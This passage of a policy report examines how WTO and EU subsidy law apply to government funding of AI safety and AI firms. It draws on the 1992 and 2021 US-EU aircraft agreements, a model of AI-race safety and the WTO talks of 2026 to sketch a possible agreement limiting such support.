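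| Recipients | For environmental upgrades, every firm able to use the equipment | Any developer in the country, whoever owns it |
| Results | No duty to publish | Open to rivals, except details that would help an attacker |
| Checking | Advance notice, review by WTO staff, arbitration | The same, with advice from government AI testing institutes |

The hardest part would be deciding what counts as safety work. Researchers began training models on human ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and the technique then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. A broad definition could have let a government pay for three quarters of one of the most valuable commercial advances in AI, while a strict one might exclude the research that matters most, because work on controlling a model often makes it more useful.

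Governments whose firms compete with a subsidised AI champion would probably also demand an exclusion for frontier models, similar to the one for civil aircraft under the old research protection. Negotiators excluded civil aircraft because they expected separate rules for them, but those rules never came in the form they expected.

A protected category of subsidies would matter mainly to firms that also sell chips, servers or robots, because the SCM Agreement does not cover most support for online models. It could still encourage disclosure, since governments that now ignore their reporting duties would have a reason to comply if reporting brought legal protection. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) includes better transparency on subsidies in its account of the EU's position, and Naidu's later paper reports that the EU would treat notified measures more favourably than others.

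### A safety label can hide protection

The strongest argument against a special category is that a government can write the safety test to suit its own champion. It could choose a security standard that only the domestic chip meets, or rate models mainly on tasks in the national language. Outsiders might not notice, because testers have legitimate reasons to keep part of their work secret. Safety tests could also make it harder for poorer countries without a respected testing laboratory to export AI. The African Group already complains that strict sustainability standards endanger its members' exports.

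Safety funding can also subsidise a firm's other work. If the state pays €100 million for safety research that a firm had planned to do anyway, the firm has €100 million more for everything else. Once safety funding is protected, firms have an incentive to describe ordinary product work as safety work.

These are good reasons for narrow rules, but WTO panels do have some practice in judging whether a stated purpose is genuine. Colombia once defended its tariffs on clothing and shoes as a measure against money laundering. Naidu recounts that the panel found no mention of money laundering in the decree, and that the supporting statements all dated from after the dispute began. The Appellate Body later applied a more lenient test, asking only whether the tariffs were incapable of serving that purpose, but it still rejected the defence because Colombia had not shown that they were necessary.

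The panel on the American clean energy credits returned to the stricter approach and looked for the purpose in the law's text, the record and the structure of the bonus. Zhou notes that the panel treated an explicit statement of purpose as relevant but not essential. Galbraith and Wu conclude that the purpose has to be part of the design from the start.

A government that pays for AI safety should pay most attention to how the subsidy is structured. A scheme that paid every developer, and paid the safe ones more, would share the weakness of the clean energy bonus. Zhou adds that a government should not do what it calls wrong. If it describes untested models as dangerous in the subsidy contract while its ministries use them, a complainant will cite the contract against it.

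It is unsettled whether the GATT's exceptions can excuse a banned subsidy at all. A government should therefore write a clause that needs no exception, and keep evidence of the clause's purpose in case it has to argue for one.

### Two drafts of a clause for the sample package

Suppose the ministry's first draft reads:

> The ministry pays 80% of each instalment on signature. It pays the rest when the national laboratory finds the model safe and the firm confirms the model runs on trusted chips, meaning chips made in this country. It adds 5% in any year when certified servers sell in five or more foreign markets. The aim is national leadership in safe AI.

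The lawyers return this version:

The ministry pays each instalment only after the firm has completed the safety steps due by the payment date. An accredited laboratory in any country may test the model against the published standard. The firm must keep the model's weights on hardware that meets the published security standard, but the hardware may come from any country. The firm publishes its safety research, except details that would help an attacker. If it releases an untested model, it repays that year's support with interest. These conditions aim to reduce the serious accidents and misuse described in the published risk assessment.

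| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The 80% advance goes | A firm that ignored safety would have kept most of the money, which is the flaw that hurt the American clean energy bonus. |
| Any secure chip qualifies | The first draft made part of the payment depend on domestic goods, which Article 3 bans. |
| Foreign laboratories may test | This removes a possible GATS claim, and buyers abroad may trust the result more. |
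| The 5% for foreign sales goes | It was an export condition, and it had nothing to do with safety. |
| The firm publishes its research | Rivals share the gain, so harm is harder to prove. |
| The aim changes | "Leadership" is an economic aim. A risk assessment published before the decision gives the purpose a record. |

The ministry pays out the loan in stages because the firm needs money to build the model and cannot wait until the model is finished. After the money has gone out, the ministry can enforce the condition through the repayment duty.

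The second draft could still fail if the only chip that meets the security standard is the firm's own, because a complainant could then argue that the standard requires domestic chips in practice. The ministry should check before signing that at least one foreign chip passes. It would also have to change the €200 million chip bonus, a separate measure with its own banned condition.

The redraft removes only the problems that the clause itself would have created. The cheap loan and the overpriced shares are still subsidies for one firm, and a foreign government can still try to prove harm. If it succeeds and the subsidizing government withdraws the support, the safety duties end too, unless they also exist in ordinary law. Governments should therefore put the minimum safety duties in legislation and use contracts to go beyond them.

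### Would safety count in the EU's weighing of effects?

Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission may weigh a subsidy's positive effects, including those on EU policy goals. The regulation's preamble mentions research, environmental protection and social standards. Published safety research should count as a positive effect, and a promise to share test results with European authorities might too.

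The sample champion would struggle to show that the safety benefit required so much distortion, because a state could get the firm's models tested without overpaying for its shares by €200 million. Much of the testing would also be compulsory for a firm that sells its models in Europe, so it could not be credited to the subsidy. Safety could decide a close case, perhaps where a foreign state had paid mainly for research that the firm made public, but it would rarely outweigh a large capital injection.

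State aid law gives a more definite advantage. A large firm that publishes its results widely can receive more research aid, with the normal limit for industrial research rising from 50% to 65% of a project's cost. On a €60 million safety research project, that is €39 million instead of €30 million. The EU is stricter than the old Article 8 about compliance costs. It generally does not allow aid to help firms meet EU standards already in force, because they have to meet them anyway.

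### Do subsidy limits slow an AI race?

Strict limits on subsidies could improve safety, because cheap public money lets developers move faster, and developers in a race may cut corners. But safety costs money, and strict limits could stop a government from paying for it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes a small model that helps show when each argument holds.

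In the model, competing developers buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The key assumption is that a more powerful AI system may be harder to make safe. If this effect is strong, cheaper computing power for everybody makes the race more dangerous, because performance improves faster than safety.

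In one modeled case, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing used for them. If a 1% gain in performance makes a given safety effort 1.5% less effective, doubling the computing for both lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%. If the same gain makes safety effort only 0.5% less effective, doubling the computing raises those odds by about 19%. Nobody knows whether 1.5% or 0.5% is closer to the truth for frontier AI.

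The results for a subsidy to a single developer depend on its size. A modest subsidy can reduce safety, while a very large one improves it because the favoured developer gets so far ahead that it can invest in safety. When powerful models are much harder to make safe than less powerful ones, subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising a weaker competitor, because a closer race tempts both to cut corners. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals also often reduces safety.

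Governments usually back a national champion that trails the leading firms, with sums that are small beside private investment. In the model, such subsidies are likely to make the race more dangerous. Only a huge subsidy to a single firm reliably helps, and that is also the kind most open to challenge under trade rules. But the model does not include rival governments. If the United States, China and the EU each heavily subsidized a champion, no firm would get far enough ahead to slow down, and an agreed limit on subsidies might be safer for all three.

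The model is too simple to settle the matter because it assumes that computing is the only input, that developers know everything about each other, and that none can enter or leave the race. Its subsidy also lowers the price of all computing, which a developer can use for performance as easily as for safety. A condition that reserved the extra computing for safety research, with a baseline and an audit, would make it harder to use the subsidy for performance. Jensen and his co-authors cite earlier work in which rewards for safe development lowered risk without the loss of useful innovation that taxes on unsafe development could cause.

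Subsidies can also end up with a firm the government did not intend to fund. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* notes that when a government subsidizes companies that use AI models, a model developer can respond by changing its fee. If the developer collects part of the subsidy this way, a safety condition that binds only the users would not cover it.

Subsidy law probably does little to slow an AI race, because it covers few subsidies for online models, its rulings take years, and private investors pay for most frontier training. It also poses little threat to safety funding, at least for now. Programmes the size of Britain's £15 million scheme do not take sales from anyone, so no government has a reason to complain. The risk would be greater if a company with large hardware exports received hundreds of millions in safety funding. Even then, a government could answer most complaints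 well if it published the results and opened the funding to foreign-owned developers.

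## Negotiating limits on support for AI firms

Governments that fund AI could agree in advance how much support each may give, instead of suing each other over subsidies already paid. The United States and Europe have tried this twice for aircraft, with numerical limits in 1992 and general principles in 2021.

### The 1992 aircraft agreement

The agreement grew out of an American complaint in 1989 about German guarantees that protected Airbus against exchange-rate losses, according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal. Under the *Agreement on Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, neither side could give new direct support for producing aircraft. Direct support for developing a new aircraft could cover at most 33% of the development cost, in two parts:

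- up to 25% at an interest rate no lower than the government's own cost of borrowing
- up to 8% more at a rate at least one percentage point above that cost

The manufacturer had to repay the money within 17 years through a royalty on each delivery. Before committing any money, a government also needed a cautious appraisal showing that the project could reasonably be expected to recover all its costs in that time.

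These limits mostly affected European launch aid, so the agreement also capped indirect support, such as the research funding that helped Boeing. The yearly benefit could not exceed 3% of the national industry's turnover in large civil aircraft, or 4% of any one firm's. Research counted toward these caps only if it had identifiably lowered a manufacturer's costs, and it did not count if both sides' manufacturers could use the results on equal terms.

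For each new aircraft, a government had to tell the other side the total support, its share of the development cost, the expected return, the repayment period and the sales forecast, but it could withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security. Both governments also promised not to start trade cases on their own initiative against support within the limits. But the agreement named no arbitrator, so a government that was still dissatisfied after consultations could do little except suspend the agreement or leave it.

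Disclosure was a problem from the start. *U.S.-EC Aircraft Agreement* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that Europe's list of existing support left out key terms such as interest rates and royalty payments. The agreement barred Europe from making those terms more generous, but US officials could not detect a change without knowing the original terms.

The limits also did not match WTO law. FlightGlobal reported that European governments planned to lend 30% of the A380's $12 billion development cost, which was within the 33% cap. The United States argued that the loans also had to meet the WTO's 1994 subsidy rules, and a WTO panel later found that they were subsidies. The 1992 agreement compared a loan's interest rate with the government's cost of borrowing, while the WTO compares it with what a private lender would charge, so a loan could easily meet the agreement's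 terms and still be a subsidy under WTO law.

By 2004 the US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, was urging Europe to end launch aid. According to FlightGlobal, he said Boeing did not want Europe to finance a competitor to Boeing's planned 787. When the United States withdrew that October, the European Commission called the withdrawal invalid, saying Washington had neither given a year's notice nor shown a European violation. Washington rejected this reading, according to the US Office of Trade Agreements Negotiations and Compliance.

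### What happened to prices

*Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (Irwin and Pavcnik, 2001) compared aircraft prices before and after the agreement, using data from 1985 to 1998. It controlled for differences between aircraft models and, in various combinations, for economic growth, oil prices, market concentration and a general time trend. Prices were between 3.7% and 9.4% higher from 1992 onwards, depending on the controls. The study's headline figure is 3.7%, or $3.7 million on a $100 million aircraft.

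The economists also estimated how airlines choose between wide-body aircraft, and used those estimates to simulate a rise in manufacturers' costs. A price increase of 3.7% to 7.5% matched a rise of about 5% to 10% in the cost of making one more aircraft. This is plausible because the agreement banned production support and required a repayment on each delivery, which made cutting the price to win an order less attractive.

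Boeing's prices rose about as much as Airbus's. This fits standard models of competition between two firms, in which one firm's higher price lets the other charge more. Airlines therefore probably paid for part of what taxpayers saved. But competition does not seem to have weakened. In the study's simplest version, the margin between price and cost fell from 36% of the price in the early 1970s to 15% in the late 1990s.

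The evidence is only suggestive. The agreement covered both manufacturers from the same date, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and some other change in the early 1990s could explain part of the increase. Irwin and Pavcnik acknowledge this, and had no public figures on how far subsidies fell.

An AI agreement that required developers to repay support through a fee on each sale would probably raise prices too. The increase might be smaller than for aircraft, because customers could switch to developers whose governments had not signed. Developers covered by the agreement would then lose business.

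### The 2021 Understanding

The 2021 Understanding contains no percentages. The United States and the EU each stated that they intend to:

- finance the development and production of large civil aircraft on market terms
- fund research through an open and transparent process, and make the results of fully government-funded research widely available where the law allows
- avoid research funding and specific support, such as tax breaks for their own manufacturer, that would harm the other side
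- work together against non-market practices in other countries

On the last point, the two sides planned to share information about other countries' subsidies and consider joint action, including where governments prevent their airlines from buying aircraft on commercial grounds. The text names no country, but AirInsight's *How will aircraft funding change after the trade dispute?* interprets it as aimed at China. A working group led by the trade ministers was to develop the principles further.

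The Understanding does not define "market terms". Boeing said at the time that the Understanding "commits the EU to address launch aid", while Airbus's commercial chief welcomed it only in general terms.

In the sample loan, the firm's general borrowing rate of 6% and the 11% that a private lender would charge on this loan are both market rates. Annual interest on €2 billion would be €120 million at the first rate and €220 million at the second, so the two governments, using different definitions, could disagree by €100 million a year while each sincerely claimed to follow the agreement. The dispute over the European Investment Bank's 2026 loan to Airbus is partly a disagreement of this kind.

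### Drafting an AI agreement

| Element | Aircraft precedent | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 33% of development cost | 33% of a model's development cost |
| Market rate | "Market terms", undefined | The terms accepted by private investors who supply at least a third of the money |
| Disclosure | Yearly reports; governments reported share purchases but the cap excluded them | Prompt reports on computing time, share purchases and their prices |
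| Safety | Research open to both sides did not count | Published safety research does not count, up to 5% of development cost |
| Outsiders | Joint work on other countries' practices | Limited matching of an outsider's documented support |

If the sample firm's next model costs €5 billion to develop, a 33% cap allows €1.65 billion, so the €2 billion loan is €350 million too large. The government could cut the loan to meet the cap, but that alone would not make the loan fair. If the government borrows at 3%, the minimum interest under the 1992 formula would be €53.5 million a year, €128 million less than the €181.5 million a private lender would charge at 11%.

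The negotiators would also have to define development cost. The 1992 agreement listed the items that counted, such as design work, flight tests and prototypes, and used the lower of the estimated and actual cost. For an AI model, it is unclear whether to count failed experiments, or chips that will also train later models. If only the final training run counted and it cost €1 billion, the limit would fall to €330 million. A percentage cap also favours the biggest spenders, since a developer that spent €30 billion on a model could receive €9.9 billion.

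The market-rate rule would require private investors to join on the same terms, which avoids an argument about the right interest rate. The sample loan and share purchase would both break the rule, because no private investor would accept the government's terms. The rule is less useful for a firm that cannot attract private money. In that case, the agreement could either let an independent valuer set a rate or bar the support. Barring it would be simpler but would exclude many of the firms that governments most want to help.

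A cap is still useful alongside this rule because any estimated market rate may be wrong. An error of one percentage point amounts to €16.5 million a year on a loan of €1.65 billion, and €50 million a year on a loan of €5 billion.

Free computing should count towards the cap, and probably at more than its price, because the firm never repays it. At an 11% discount rate, the interest saved on the sample loan over ten years is worth about €940 million today, or 47% of the amount lent. A euro of free computing is therefore worth about two euros of this loan. At that rate, the €500 million of computing time would use up €1 billion of the €1.65 billion allowance and leave €650 million for a loan.

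The 1992 agreement did not cap share purchases and only warned in general terms against using them to undermine its limits. Copying this in an AI agreement would encourage governments to replace capped loans with share purchases, so the agreement should at least apply the market-rate rule to both.

The safety allowance for the sample model would be €250 million, or 5% of its development cost. Requiring publication follows the 1992 treatment of shared research and gives competitors some of the benefit. The ceiling limits how much product work firms could relabel as safety work.

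Governments will not accept a cap if a competitor outside the agreement can spend freely. A matching clause would let them exceed the cap by as much as an outsider is proven to have given a competing firm. But if China lent a developer €3 billion, every signatory with a competing developer could exceed the cap by the same amount, and the cap would do little to limit spending. The clause would need a short expiry date and an arbitrator to check the evidence.

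The agreement would also need an arbitrator for ordinary disputes, which the 1992 agreement lacked. In return, the signatories could promise not to challenge support within the limits. That promise would not bind other countries, so Canada could still bring a WTO case against a loan the signatories had allowed.

### Why an AI deal would be harder

Military secrecy is a serious obstacle because armed forces and paying customers often use the same models. Under a security exemption as broad as the one in the 1992 agreement, a government could route a loan through its defence ministry and disclose nothing. Governments could partly address this by sharing the totals confidentially. The 1992 agreement protected confidential information and barred governments from using it in trade disputes, and similar protections should make disclosure easier to accept.

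China was not a party to either aircraft agreement. This mattered less in 1992, when China had no airliner that threatened Boeing or Airbus, than it would for AI, where Chinese developers and chipmakers already compete abroad. A deal between only the United States and Europe would limit their own support but not that of China, one of the largest funders. China seems to have little reason to join an agreement written by others to limit its support.

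A cap on public money would rarely affect a leading developer that raises most of its money privately, but it would affect challengers whose governments are trying to make up for a lack of private investors. The United States could therefore accept a cap without giving up much, so other governments would probably demand limits on military contracts, tax relief and cheap electricity in return, much as Europe obtained limits on indirect support in 1992.

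The 1992 formula would allow the sample firm, with yearly sales of €4 billion, to receive €160 million a year in indirect support. That support would be very hard to measure, because almost any government-funded improvement to a general-purpose model could lower the cost of the commercial version. FlightGlobal already considered the 1992 definition of indirect support too imprecise.

Verification is also weak, since most WTO members have not filed their latest subsidy reports. The WTO says its subsidies committee plans a webinar in early 2027 on using AI tools to prepare these reports. That may help governments short of staff but not those that prefer to hide their support. State supercomputers are a promising place to start verification because they keep usage logs, while credits for private data centres would be harder to track.

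Negotiators would need a common definition of what they were limiting, and agreeing on one could be difficult. Fetzer and colleagues measured how similarly the G7 countries and China describe their industrial-policy aims, and found the least similarity on frontier technology and AI. However, different wording does not prove different interests, and the documents range from laws to strategy papers.

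### The WTO talks at the end of 2026

WTO members have treated reform of the organisation as a shared priority since June 2022. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records that a day of talks at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé produced no meaningful outcome. In June, members appointed ambassadors to lead discussions on four subjects, including the "level playing field", which covers subsidies.

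Members disagree on what that phrase means. Naidu describes an EU submission from January 2026 that targets excessive subsidies, opaque support through state-owned firms and unlimited guarantees, and asks for rules that go beyond the current SCM Agreement. Many developing countries want room to build their own industries, while China says that market share and trade balances are not measures of fairness. There is also some distrust of the agenda. Third World Network reports complaints that an earlier paper relied on a 2020 proposal by the United States, the EU and Japan, which several developing countries had opposed.

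In August the ambassador leading the subsidy discussions warned that they could become a broad new negotiating round without a clearer scope. Kanth also quotes the ambassadors as saying that members are "not engaged in a negotiation, but in a discussion". According to the WTO (2026), the level-playing-field group considered papers from Australia and Paraguay in October and continued discussing transparency. Paraguay wants to add farm subsidies, which would widen the subject.

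Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) quotes an expert who found the October reports "soul destroying reading". On 30 November, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala told members that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations and urged them to use 2027 to prepare for the next ministerial conference, due in 2028 (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). A general WTO agreement on AI subsidies before that conference looks very unlikely.

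A smaller group of countries could agree on limits without waiting for the rest of the WTO's members. The EU wants the WTO to make such agreements easier, but members outside a group can still block its agreement from becoming part of WTO law, as they have done with the e-commerce text. The 1992 aircraft agreement avoided this problem because it was a separate treaty between two parties. They promised to propose similar rules to other countries, but their own limits took effect without those countries joining.

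Fetzer and colleagues recommend reporting thresholds, clearer security exceptions and coordination among willing governments, because major economies will not give up strategic subsidies. For AI, governments would probably find it easiest to agree first to disclose the computing time they give firms and the shares they buy in them, since this does not require any government to spend less. Disclosure would also provide the figures needed to negotiate a cap on support later.
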